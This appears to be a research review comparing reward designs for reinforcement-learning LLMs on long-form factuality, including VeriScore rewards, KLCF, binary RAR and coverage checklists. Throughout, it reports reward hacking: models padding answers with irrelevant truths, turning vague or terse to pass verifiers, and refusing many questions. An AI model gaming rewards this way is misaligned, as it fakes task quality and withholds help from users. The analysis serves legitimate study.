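Chen and colleagues had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions that resemble real users' requests but call for facts, such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" They used about 3,000 of them to teach the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason about facts before answering. The model was shown two worked examples and wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise of the ten. They used the other questions, about 4,000, for reinforcement learning, sampling four answers to each.

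That makes about 16,000 answers to check. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, so checking them one by one would take about 22 days. Chen and colleagues cut the time to less than five seconds per answer, or under a day for the whole run. Their version sends all of an answer's sentences to the claim extractor together, runs the Google searches at the same time, and has the verifier label the claims in parallel. To reach that speed, they ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for extraction and labelling on 32 GPUs, the same number they used to update the model being trained.

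For the final evaluation, the researchers used the original VeriScore, which uses different models than the training verifier for both steps. A model that had merely learned the training verifier's quirks would therefore score worse. But both versions count a claim as unsupported when the search is inconclusive, so the evaluation can't show whether the model learned to avoid true but obscure claims.

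### Results against DPO

The DPO baseline started from the same fine-tuned model. For each question, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers and took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference was more than 0.1 and the lengths were within 10% of each other. The length condition was meant to keep the model from learning to write shorter answers.

Each cell in the table gives factual precision, then the number of supported claims, then the win rate against the base model, with GPT-4o as judge.

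| | Base model | DPO | GRPO with precision and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0%, 36.8 | 79.7%, 32.4, 47.2% | 79.4%, 37.2, 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3%, 30.7 | 70.5%, 26.6, 33.7% | 70.3%, 30.8, 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2%, 30.7 | 79.2%, 33.9, 32.5% | 79.7%, 36.9, 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9%, 10.3 | 46.6%, 12.1, 48.3% | 47.1%, 14.8, 59.8% |
| Factory, hard questions | 22.2%, 7.8 | 50.9%, 16.4, 30.1% | 54.8%, 20.2, 47.1% |
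| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3%, 28.3 | 79.7%, 33.0, 35.0% | 77.1%, 34.3, 52.8% |
| **Average** | 45.0%, 23.5 | 67.8%, 25.7, 37.8% | 68.1%, 29.0, 54.4% |

Chen and colleagues report the model in the last column as their main result. They trained it with λ = 0, so its reward has no detail term. It still made 23% more supported claims than the base model, and its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 per answer to 10.8. Reinforcement learning produced only part of the gain in precision, because the initial fine-tuning had already raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, while cutting supported claims to 17.5.

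DPO was about as precise as the full method, but GPT-4o usually preferred the base model's answers to DPO's. The comparison isn't quite fair to DPO, because its training pairs contained no preference signal. When Chen and colleagues trained with GRPO on the precision term alone, the win rate against the base model was 43.5%. By that measure, about 6 of the 17 points between DPO and the full method come from the change of training method, and the other 11 come from the relevance term.

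LongFact and the biographies also raise the average win rate, which is 54.4% overall but 50.4% on the other four sets. The safer reading is that training kept the answers about as helpful as before, which is all the relevance term was meant to do.

In one published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model gave dozens of names, dates and figures, many of them invented, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model named no founder and gave no count of emergency visits, but it gave the hospital's address twice and noted that the hospital offers many medical specialties. Leaving out the invented details helps the reader, but much of the answer would be true of almost any large hospital.

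### What happens when a term is removed

Chen and colleagues then varied the reward and averaged the results over the six sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
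| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the best factuality results in the table, with the highest precision and over 60% more supported claims than the base model, but it has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The Leon Wildes answer has a more severe form of this problem. Adding the relevance term lowered precision by 7.4 points and raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%.

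The detail term made a surprisingly large difference for its size. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. The detail term may have led the model to start padding its answers early in training, when they contained fewer claims, and the precision term may then have rewarded the padding. Some of the difference may also be chance, because the table gives a single result for each setting and doesn't estimate the variation between runs.

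Precision alone didn't shorten the answers. The model in this table made more supported claims than the base model, and many more than the fine-tuned model that came before it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, write that a factuality reward by itself led to much shorter and less detailed answers in their experiments. The 1 in the denominator may help to explain why the answers didn't get shorter here, since it lowers the reward for very short answers, but this is an inference and probably not the whole explanation. For an answer with 30 claims, ten more of the same accuracy would add less than 0.01 to the reward. If 21 of the 30 claims were supported, adding ten safe, general truths instead would raise the precision term from 0.68 to 0.76.

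At λ = 0.1 the gaming returned, and the win rate fell to 45.7% despite the relevance term. A larger detail term also increases the incentive to guess. The model trained on precision and relevance averages about 29 supported claims out of 40 per answer. With no detail term, adding a claim to such an answer raises the expected reward only if the claim has at least a 71% chance of being supported. The threshold drops to 70% at λ = 0.01 and 62% at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 0.1 barely lowered precision, but each answer would contain an average of 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8.

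Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable, depending on whether the user wants a more direct answer or extra background. They chose the weights by hand, and the table covers only two nonzero values of λ and one of μ. Those values may not suit another model. For instance, if its answers were twice as long, winning a comparison would offset the penalty for about twice as many unsupported claims. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, which also judged relevance during training, and nobody checked the final answers by hand. Later papers, including *Only Say What You Know*, have used versions of this reward as a baseline.

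### KLCF: a checklist, a general reward and a length penalty

In September 2025, a group at Baidu proposed a sum with more parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their method KLCF and do most of the fact-checking before training starts. For each question, the untrained model writes eight answers, and a verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and minor points, the researchers have a checklist of about 11 supported facts per question. They also use the verified claims to train a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory how likely a new claim is to be true. With the weights that worked best, the reward is

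$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

R<sub>recall</sub> is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. R<sub>precision</sub> is the same share, but counts only the checklist facts that the answer mentions. R<sub>truth</sub> is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims. The general reward comes from a small Skywork model trained on human preferences. Li, Wang and colleagues use it in place of a KL penalty to keep the writing readable, because they start from a model that has had no instruction training. The format score is −1 if the reasoning and the answer aren't in the right places, and 0 otherwise.

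The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens and then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048. Every 120 tokens beyond 850 lowers the reward by about 0.1, as much as losing the comparison does in Chen and colleagues' reward. During training, the model's output grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then levelled off.

The checklist measures coverage, whereas Chen and colleagues' detail term counts any supported claim. Facts about immigration law would match nothing on a checklist about Leon Wildes, so both checklist scores would be zero and the answer would lose up to half a point. True but off-topic claims would therefore raise the reward much less than under a relevance bonus of 0.1, though they could still raise R<sub>truth</sub>, which averages over all claims. The checklist also contains only what the untrained model already knew, so it would have few items for an obscure subject, where the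 incentive to change the subject is strongest.

Preparing the checklists and training the scoring models took about 20 hours. After that, computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. This faster method is less accurate. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the truthfulness model for the 14-billion-parameter version was right 83% of the time.

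Li, Wang and colleagues tested KLCF on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The next table shows LongFact results for the 14-billion-parameter model, starting from either the pre-trained version or one already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Recall is the average of R<sub>K</sub> with K = 64. Each win rate is against the starting model in the same half of the table.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
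|---|---|---|---|
| **From the pre-trained model** | | | |
| None | 68.5% | 0.614 | – |
| Checklist scores without truthfulness | 67.2% | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness without checklist scores | 79.3% | 0.633 | 36.8% |
| Full KLCF | 70.4% | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| **From the fine-tuned model** | | | |
| None | 76.0% | 0.403 | – |
| FActScore | 78.0% | 0.406 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 0.652 | 70.3% |
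| Full KLCF | 78.3% | 0.668 | 79.3% |

Training for truthfulness without the checklist produced the most precise answers, but the judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The sum for that run also included the general reward, with a weight of 0.1, but this didn't prevent the decline in preference. On the hard questions from Factory, the trained model's win rate was only 15.3%.

Rewarding the number of claims raised the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment the detail term lowered it. The judges' instructions probably account for much of the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which gave longer answers an advantage. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o how well an answer followed the user's instructions, so it could more easily mark down padding. The starting models also differed.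 The fine-tuned Qwen model wrote rather little, so it had more to gain from adding facts. KLCF's win rates of around 95% therefore don't show that its answers were more relevant than those of Chen and colleagues' model.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the general reward or the length penalty. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, Li, Wang and colleagues dropped the general reward and the format score, kept the length penalty and used a KL penalty to preserve the model's style. Precision on LongFact rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686, and the win rate was 97.6%. If a model already writes well, keeping it close to its original style may make the general reward unnecessary, at least when the judge looks for facts and completeness.

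## Binary retrieval-augmented reward, which pays nothing for an answer with an error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a paper from October 2025 presented at ICML 2026, Chen, Asai and colleagues train models with binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) and no preference reward. An answer gets a reward of 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, with no extra credit for relevance, detail or style.

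The method still has to balance truth against quality, because a model could get the full reward by answering every question with "I don't know". Chen, Asai and colleagues handle this by starting from a model that already writes well and using the KL penalty to penalize departures from it.

### Contradicted, supported or neither

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the prompts that call for checkable facts, saved up to ten web pages from a Google search for each, and dropped any prompt with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages of 512 tokens each, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them without splitting it into claims. Checking each answer in a single pass saves compute, which matters because training produces 256,000 answers over 2,000 steps,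 with eight answers to each of 16 prompts per step.

Binary RAR fails an answer only if a passage clearly contradicts it, whereas VeriScore rejects any claim that the search results don't support. Binary RAR's verifier is instructed to pass statements that go beyond the documents and not to count omissions as errors.

This leniency probably explains why an all-or-nothing score can work. Song, Kim and Iyyer found 55% of claims supported and 2.8% contradicted. If those rates applied independently to each claim in a 30-claim answer, only about one answer in 60 million would have every claim supported, but 43% would have no claim contradicted. If the score required support, every answer in almost every group would therefore fail, leaving no training signal. With the looser test, nearly every group of eight would contain both passes and failures.

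Real verdicts are less evenly split between pass and fail. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't build DPO pairs from the binary reward because this was inefficient on many prompts. Presumably, the sampled answers for those prompts all passed or all failed.

The looser test also gives full reward to some bad answers. Of the four answers about the Great Fire, the short answer A and the off-topic answer D would both pass. B would fail if a passage contradicted its one wrong claim, while the careless answer C could pass if the passages didn't cover any of its twelve unsupported claims. The eight passages contain about 4,100 tokens at most, so a long answer is likely to include details that none of them mentions. Vague wording can also help an answer pass, because a passage can contradict "about 10,000 people died" but not "the number of deaths is uncertain".

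### How the KL penalty stands in for a preference reward

Training with a KL penalty aims at a tilted copy of the starting model, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a binary reward, this factor is e<sup>1/β</sup> for every answer that passes and 1 for every answer that fails. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the trained model would be too. Chen, Asai and colleagues prove that their method makes answers with errors less likely but preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

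If the reward were factual precision, the factor would change with every small difference in precision. At β = 0.003, a value that worked well in the experiments, raising precision from 0.95 to 0.96 would make an answer about 28 times as likely relative to the others. The increase would be the same whether the model raised precision by correcting a mistake or by adding trivia.

The penalty can also act as a hidden preference reward. Suppose earlier training produced π<sub>ref</sub> by maximizing a preference reward h, with a penalty of strength β<sub>0</sub> for moving away from a still earlier model π<sub>0</sub>. The formula above then gives log π<sub>ref</sub> as log π<sub>0</sub> + h/β<sub>0</sub>, plus a constant for each prompt. If G is the binary reward, the new objective becomes

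$$G(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = G(y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_0}\,h(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side contains a weighted sum of factuality and preference. With β = 0.003 and β<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, the value FLAME uses for DPO, the preference reward has a weight of 0.03, so passing the verifier counts as much as 33 points of preference reward. That is a huge difference on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the preference reward could almost never make up for a detected contradiction and would mainly decide between answers with the same verdict. The equation is an idealization, because developers train models such as Qwen3 for much more than human preference.

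All-or-nothing scores pass short answers more often, so training can make answers shorter on average even if it preserves the distribution of passing answers. Suppose a model starts out writing five-claim and 20-claim answers equally often. At the pass rates calculated earlier, if training eliminated every failing answer, 68% of the model's answers would be five-claim ones.

The same reasoning suggests when a model will learn to decline a question. Suppose it originally answers correctly in 60% of its samples, declines in 1% and is wrong in the rest. Without the wrong answers, it would be correct 98% of the time. But if it were originally correct in only 0.1% of samples and declined in 1%, it would end up declining 91% of the time.

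When the penalty strength β was 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The formula doesn't explain the difference, since at either value e<sup>1/β</sup> is so large that almost no failing answers would remain at the optimum. Training presumably stops well before the optimum, and the penalty affects which changes the model makes up to then.

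A KL penalty can only preserve good behavior a model already has, and it doesn't reward the model for writing better than before. It would be of little use for a model without instruction training, like the one KLCF started from.

### Results on Qwen3

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and measured hallucination on four sets of questions. Two of the sets, biographies and WildHallucinations, require long answers, and the other two, PopQA and GPQA, require short ones. WildHallucinations asks about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The researchers also tested general ability on ten benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. These include PopQA and GPQA, this time without the option of declining to answer.

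The table's first three columns give the share of claims that the verifier doesn't support, so lower is better. AlpacaEval is a win rate against a reference model, adjusted for length. The DPO baseline used pairs chosen using VeriScore, and the preference baseline used a language-model judge's score as its only reward.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average of the two | AlpacaEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
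|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | |
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| Preference reward | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% | 62.2 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | | |
| None | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% | 41.7% | 58.7 |
| DPO | 73.4% | 43.9% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 58.1 |
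| Preference reward | 82.6% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 42.3% | 56.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% | 38.4% | 57.5 |
| Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 58.2 |

The starting rate for Qwen3-8B is 76.2% on biographies alone and 61.9% on average across the two long-form sets. The 39.3% reduction that Chen, Asai and colleagues report in their abstract is the relative fall in that average, from 61.9% to 37.5%.

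Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rates, but its advantage over the VeriScore reward varied. On WildHallucinations, the two 8B models were nearly tied. The VeriScore runs were also half as long, because the researchers stopped them after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other abilities. More training might have lowered their hallucination rates further, but it would probably have reduced helpfulness even more. On the other hand, the evaluation used the same prompts for extracting and labelling claims as the VeriScore reward, which should have favoured the models trained with that reward.

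The difference in helpfulness is clearer for Qwen3-8B. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 12.5 points with the VeriScore reward and by 0.8 with binary RAR. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate fell by 3.3 points with VeriScore and rose by 1.3 with binary RAR. The VeriScore reward did better on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 87.2 to 88.7 with VeriScore and fell to 85.2 with binary RAR.

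Binary RAR training cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of supported claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. (These averages imply hallucination rates of 71% and 37%, lower than those in the table, probably because the table averages the rates of individual biographies.) If the model had learned to make up claims that the documents couldn't contradict, its biographies would still contain many unsupported claims, so the results suggest that it didn't often do this on biographies.

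The model also learned to decline short questions, including 55.2% of those in PopQA. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all PopQA questions to 26.8%, and it lost fewer than 15% of its correct answers. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% before. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so the training hadn't erased its knowledge.

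### Does partial credit invite gaming?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that continuous factuality scores are easier to exploit. They found that models trained on VeriScore learned to add true but irrelevant information and to replace specific details with general statements that are trivially true. Adding true information does raise the precision of any answer that contains an error. Under binary RAR, no change can raise the reward of an answer that already passes. Adding another true claim never raises the reward of any answer, and trying to add one might introduce a contradiction.

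But the comparison is weak evidence about combined rewards, because the VeriScore baseline had no term for relevance or preference. Its reward is the percentage of supported claims. The appendix gives one prompt to extract claims and one to label them, and neither covers the quality of the answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model also lost helpfulness when trained on precision alone, and adding a relevance term made up for the loss. Binary RAR did better than a factuality reward and a preference reward used separately, but Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't test it against a reward that combines them.

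They did try three variants of the reward, and all three had problems with helpfulness or style.

- One variant gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore of at least 0.5, and 0 to the rest. It lowered helpfulness even though it was binary, so a binary score is not enough by itself. A model can still pad an answer to get it over the threshold.
- Another rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model responded with correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
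- The last kept the whole-answer verifier but asked it for a grade from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier favoured.

The third variant comes closest to a direct test because it mainly changes the scale. However, the grade measures the verifier's confidence that an answer is free of errors, and answers without errors can get anything from 8 to 10. The model could therefore raise its reward by changing the style of an already correct answer. This is a reason to avoid such grades, but it doesn't show that partial credit for partly correct answers would have the same effect.

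Models can game binary RAR too, because a short or vague answer that contradicts nothing gets the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues' own model did this when the KL penalty was too weak, although they write in a summary for lay readers that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". Any protection against such answers comes from the penalty, which would also help a continuous reward.

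### An independent comparison with a combined reward

In *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), researchers at Peking University and Microsoft trained five models with both kinds of reward. Their comparison is more relevant to the choice between combination rules because their VeriScore baseline adds terms for detail and relevance, following Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The appendix gives the formula for this baseline but not the weights of its terms.

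The next table averages the results over five sets of questions. Each cell gives factual precision, then recall (R<sub>K</sub>), then F1@K, all in percent.

| | Before training | VeriScore, detail and relevance | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1, 75.0, 60.6 | 55.5, 73.4, 59.9 | 54.9, 73.2, 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2, 79.4, 65.6 | 60.3, 78.0, 65.2 | 62.7, 76.2, 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7, 79.9, 67.5 | 64.9, 81.1, 69.2 | 63.8, 80.7, 68.5 |
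| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4, 63.2, 55.8 | 54.4, 73.5, 59.5 | 54.6, 74.8, 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9, 67.7, 61.5 | 63.0, 80.6, 68.0 | 62.6, 81.0, 68.1 |

Neither reward has a consistent advantage. Across the five models, the combined reward averages 59.6% precision and 77.3% recall, and binary RAR averages 59.7% precision and 77.2% recall. The largest difference in precision is 2.4 points, for Qwen3-8B, and nearly all of it comes from the hard questions in Factory. On those questions, precision is 10.7 points higher with binary RAR, but recall is 11.2 points lower.

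The two rewards also improved precision very little, which is hard to reconcile with Chen, Asai and colleagues' results. In their experiments, binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In *Only Say What You Know*, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Recall on biographies barely changed either, so the training seems to have had little effect on how the model writes them. Differences in the training prompts, the length of training or the strength of the KL penalty could explain the discrepancy. *Only Say What You Know* also tests a method of its own, and its baselines may have been tuned less carefully.

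Their results show that these models had room to improve. In their method, VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer. This supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. For Qwen3-14B, precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5% and recall fell by only about one point.

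The two Llama models gained much more recall than the Qwen models, and by nearly the same amount under both rewards. Binary RAR gives no credit for extra claims, so it probably didn't cause the 13-point rise in Llama-3.1-8B's recall. The researchers first had to teach the Llama models to reason before answering. If the baseline scores were measured before that step, the step could account for much of the gain.

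The paper calls recall "helpfulness", but recall measures only detail. The comparison therefore can't show whether the relevance term kept answers on topic, or whether readers would have preferred one reward's answers to the other's.

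## Five rewards compared on the same two models

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each group chose its own models, prompts and judges. *From Refuse to Richness* trains two models with each of five rewards and keeps everything else the same for each model. The models are Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The experiments also measure coverage directly, whereas most earlier experiments counted supported claims without checking whether they were the ones the reader wanted.

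### A list of key points for each question

For each question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash separately list the points a good answer should contain, using a reference document if there is one. A model then merges the two lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points. Each point has a short description, any supporting evidence from the reference, and a required or optional label. A point labeled required in either original list is also required in the merged list.

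Let c<sub>k</sub> be 1 if an answer covers point k and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage then has the general form

$$C = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of point k. With equal weights, C is the share of points covered. The flag makes it possible to give required points more weight, so that leaving the dry summer out of an account of the Great Fire could cost less than leaving out the wind.

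The same judge that checks coverage also checks the facts. It splits the answer into sentences and labels each one as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of a source. If no clear excerpt supports a factual sentence, the judge must label it unsupported. The grounding score G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. This is a much stricter test than binary RAR, which fails an answer only when a document contradicts it.

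The five rewards are:

- **Grounding alone:** G.
- **Grounding with proxies:** G plus terms for detail and relevance, modelled on Chen and colleagues' reward.
- **Grounding and coverage:** a sum of G and C.
- **The three-part sum:** 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1V, where V is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a comparison answer and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions are to look at helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and not to focus on factuality.
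- **Coverage alone:** C.

### What each reward did

The researchers tested the models on four sets of 256 prompts. FACTS Grounding contains questions about a supplied document, and LongFact contains requests for detailed answers on general topics. The other two sets contain requests for biographies, to be written from memory in one set ("closed-book") and with a reference text in the other ("open-book"). Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B both judged the answers.

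Each table cell lists, in order, the share of answers in which every factual sentence is supported, coverage, and the number of factual sentences per answer. All three are averaged over the four sets and the two judges.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4%, 45.9%, 16.0 | 20.6%, 36.5%, 19.4 |
| Grounding alone | 41.2%, 33.4%, 11.7 | 49.6%, 22.3%, 8.9 |
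| Grounding with proxies | 30.8%, 41.8%, 19.9 | 51.2%, 16.3%, 8.6 |
| Grounding and coverage | 25.8%, 48.0%, 23.0 | 50.0%, 45.7%, 17.3 |
| Three-part sum | 27.3%, 49.9%, 24.9 | 45.1%, 43.6%, 15.2 |
| Coverage alone | 9.7%, 54.6%, 36.0 | 14.9%, 52.8%, 34.5 |

For both models, training on the grounding reward alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage. Training on the coverage reward alone increased coverage but reduced the share of fully supported answers. The two summed rewards that include coverage improved both measures over the untrained model, though Qwen's gains were small.

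The table gives little reason to choose the three-part sum, the paper's preferred reward, over the sum without relevance. Adding relevance raised both of Qwen's scores by less than two points and lowered both of the DeepSeek model's scores, one of them by five. The paper reports one result for each combination of model and reward, with no spread across training seeds, so these opposite changes may well be due to chance.

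The share of fully supported answers is an all-or-nothing score, so it also makes longer answers look worse than they are. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini judged 45.7% of the untrained Qwen model's answers fully supported, with 9.7 factual sentences per answer. If errors were independent, each sentence would have a 92% chance of being supported, and 69% of answers with 4.6 factual sentences would be fully supported. Training with grounding alone produced answers of that length, and 85.5% of them were fully supported. By this rough calculation, more than half of the gain could have come from shorter answers.

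The three-part sum does better under the same calculation. The model trained on it averaged 15.5 factual sentences per answer on FACTS Grounding and passed 60.8% of the time, which implies about 97% accuracy per sentence, the same as for grounding alone. So on this set, the model may have written three times as much without becoming less accurate. Errors tend to cluster in some answers, though, which makes long answers look more accurate in this calculation than they are. Even so, a reader who wants a thorough answer would probably choose the model trained on the three-part sum.

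### The closed-book biographies

The closed-book biographies, one of the four test sets, distort the averages for Qwen. Gemini scored the untrained model's coverage on them at 43.9%. After training, coverage was between 6% and 8% with every reward, including coverage alone. That reward nearly doubled the number of factual sentences, and it's hard to see why a model rewarded only for covering the key points would lose over 80% of its coverage. The untrained DeepSeek model scored 9.4% on the same set. The drop seems more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers tested the untrained Qwen model than from training.

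Without this set, grounding alone lowers Qwen's coverage by 5 points instead of 12.5. The proxy reward raises coverage from 48.3% to 54.5%, although it appears to lower it in the table. It also raises the share of fully supported answers from 25.2% to 40.9%. For Qwen, a reward like Chen and colleagues' may therefore have avoided the trade-off that the paper describes.

It did not do so for the DeepSeek model, whose coverage falls by more than half with or without the closed-book set. The paper's statement that grounding on that set stays close to zero for every model is inconsistent with its table. With the proxy reward, the DeepSeek model's biographies were fully supported 15.6% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 41.4% with GPT-OSS. But they were nearly empty, with 2.6 factual sentences per biography and 0.5% coverage as measured with GPT-OSS. The reward included terms for detail and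 relevance, but neither prevented this.

### Why coverage needs a second term

Rewarding coverage alone gave the highest coverage. This is unsurprising, since the researchers used the same kind of list to train and test the models. One of the two judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had also helped write the lists.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with a checklist score as the only reward. They then had three leading models from different developers compare its answers to the medical questions before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by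 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Verifier errors can't explain most of this, because the training run used a strong verifier that agreed with the judges on about 92% of checklist items. Mahmoud and colleagues instead suspect the checklists, which put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should include and less than 9% on things it should avoid. The facts that belong in an answer about a disease are easy to list, but nobody can list every false or pointless sentence that might appear with them.

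Key-point lists have the same gap, because they only list what an answer should include. A grounding term partly closes this gap by penalizing unsupported sentences, but it doesn't penalize padding that is accurate. The researchers presumably added a relevance term for that reason, though at a weight of 0.1, a win on relevance adds only a quarter as much reward as full coverage.

### How answers collapsed under grounding alone

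In early runs that used only the grounding reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. An answer with no factual sentences can't contain an unsupported one, so the easiest way to earn the full reward was to stop stating facts. The researchers then added a penalty for very short answers.

The penalty only rules out very short answers. Suppose each sentence has a 92% chance of being supported and the penalty applies below four sentences. A four-sentence answer then passes 72% of the time and a ten-sentence answer 43% of the time, so the best length under G alone is four sentences. The final results fit this reasoning, since even with the penalty the DeepSeek model wrote fewer than half as many factual sentences as before, and its coverage fell from 36.5% to 22.3%.

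Members of the same group had seen milder versions of this before. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also gave a score of 1 only to answers without unsupported claims, and they subtracted up to 0.2 for thin answers. A thin answer without errors could therefore earn 0.8, more than a detailed answer with one error, which earned at most 0.

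After training, Qwen3-4B's share of error-free biographies rose from 5% to 44%, and the number of claims fell by at least half. But the test counted refusals as error-free, and human evaluators found that the model refused about 30% of the questions. So only about 14% of the questions got a biography with content and no errors, which is still more than the original 5%.

By contrast, another all-or-nothing reward left helpfulness almost unchanged in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. That paper's more lenient verifier and KL penalty probably explain the difference. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and the shared training settings in *From Refuse to Richness* don't list one.

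### Losses on other tasks

The researchers also tested the models on two tasks that the factuality rewards weren't meant to affect: CL-bench, which tests learning from supplied material, and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the model's text with another model's. With the proxy reward, Qwen lost about half its score on both. According to the paper's text, the DeepSeek model's scores fell by roughly a factor of four, from 6.4% to 1.7% on CL-bench and from a 3.1% win rate to 0.8% in creative writing. Some of this model's figures differ between the text and the main results table, so the factor of four is only a rough guide.

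Both scores were close to zero before training, so small changes look large as proportions. If the creative-writing test had 250 prompts, for example, wins would drop from about eight to two.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) magnifies small losses in another way, because a model must meet all of a task's requirements, 16.6 on average, to solve it. Each of the 1,899 tasks requires a model to learn something new from a supplied text, such as the laws of an invented country. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

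Under that scoring, if the requirements are independent, a model that meets 85% of them solves about 6.7% of such tasks, and one that meets 78% solves about 1.6%. Because one omission is in effect enough to fail a task on the benchmark, a model that has learned to leave things out could lose most of its score by omitting only slightly more. The training reward instead fails an answer for one unsupported sentence.

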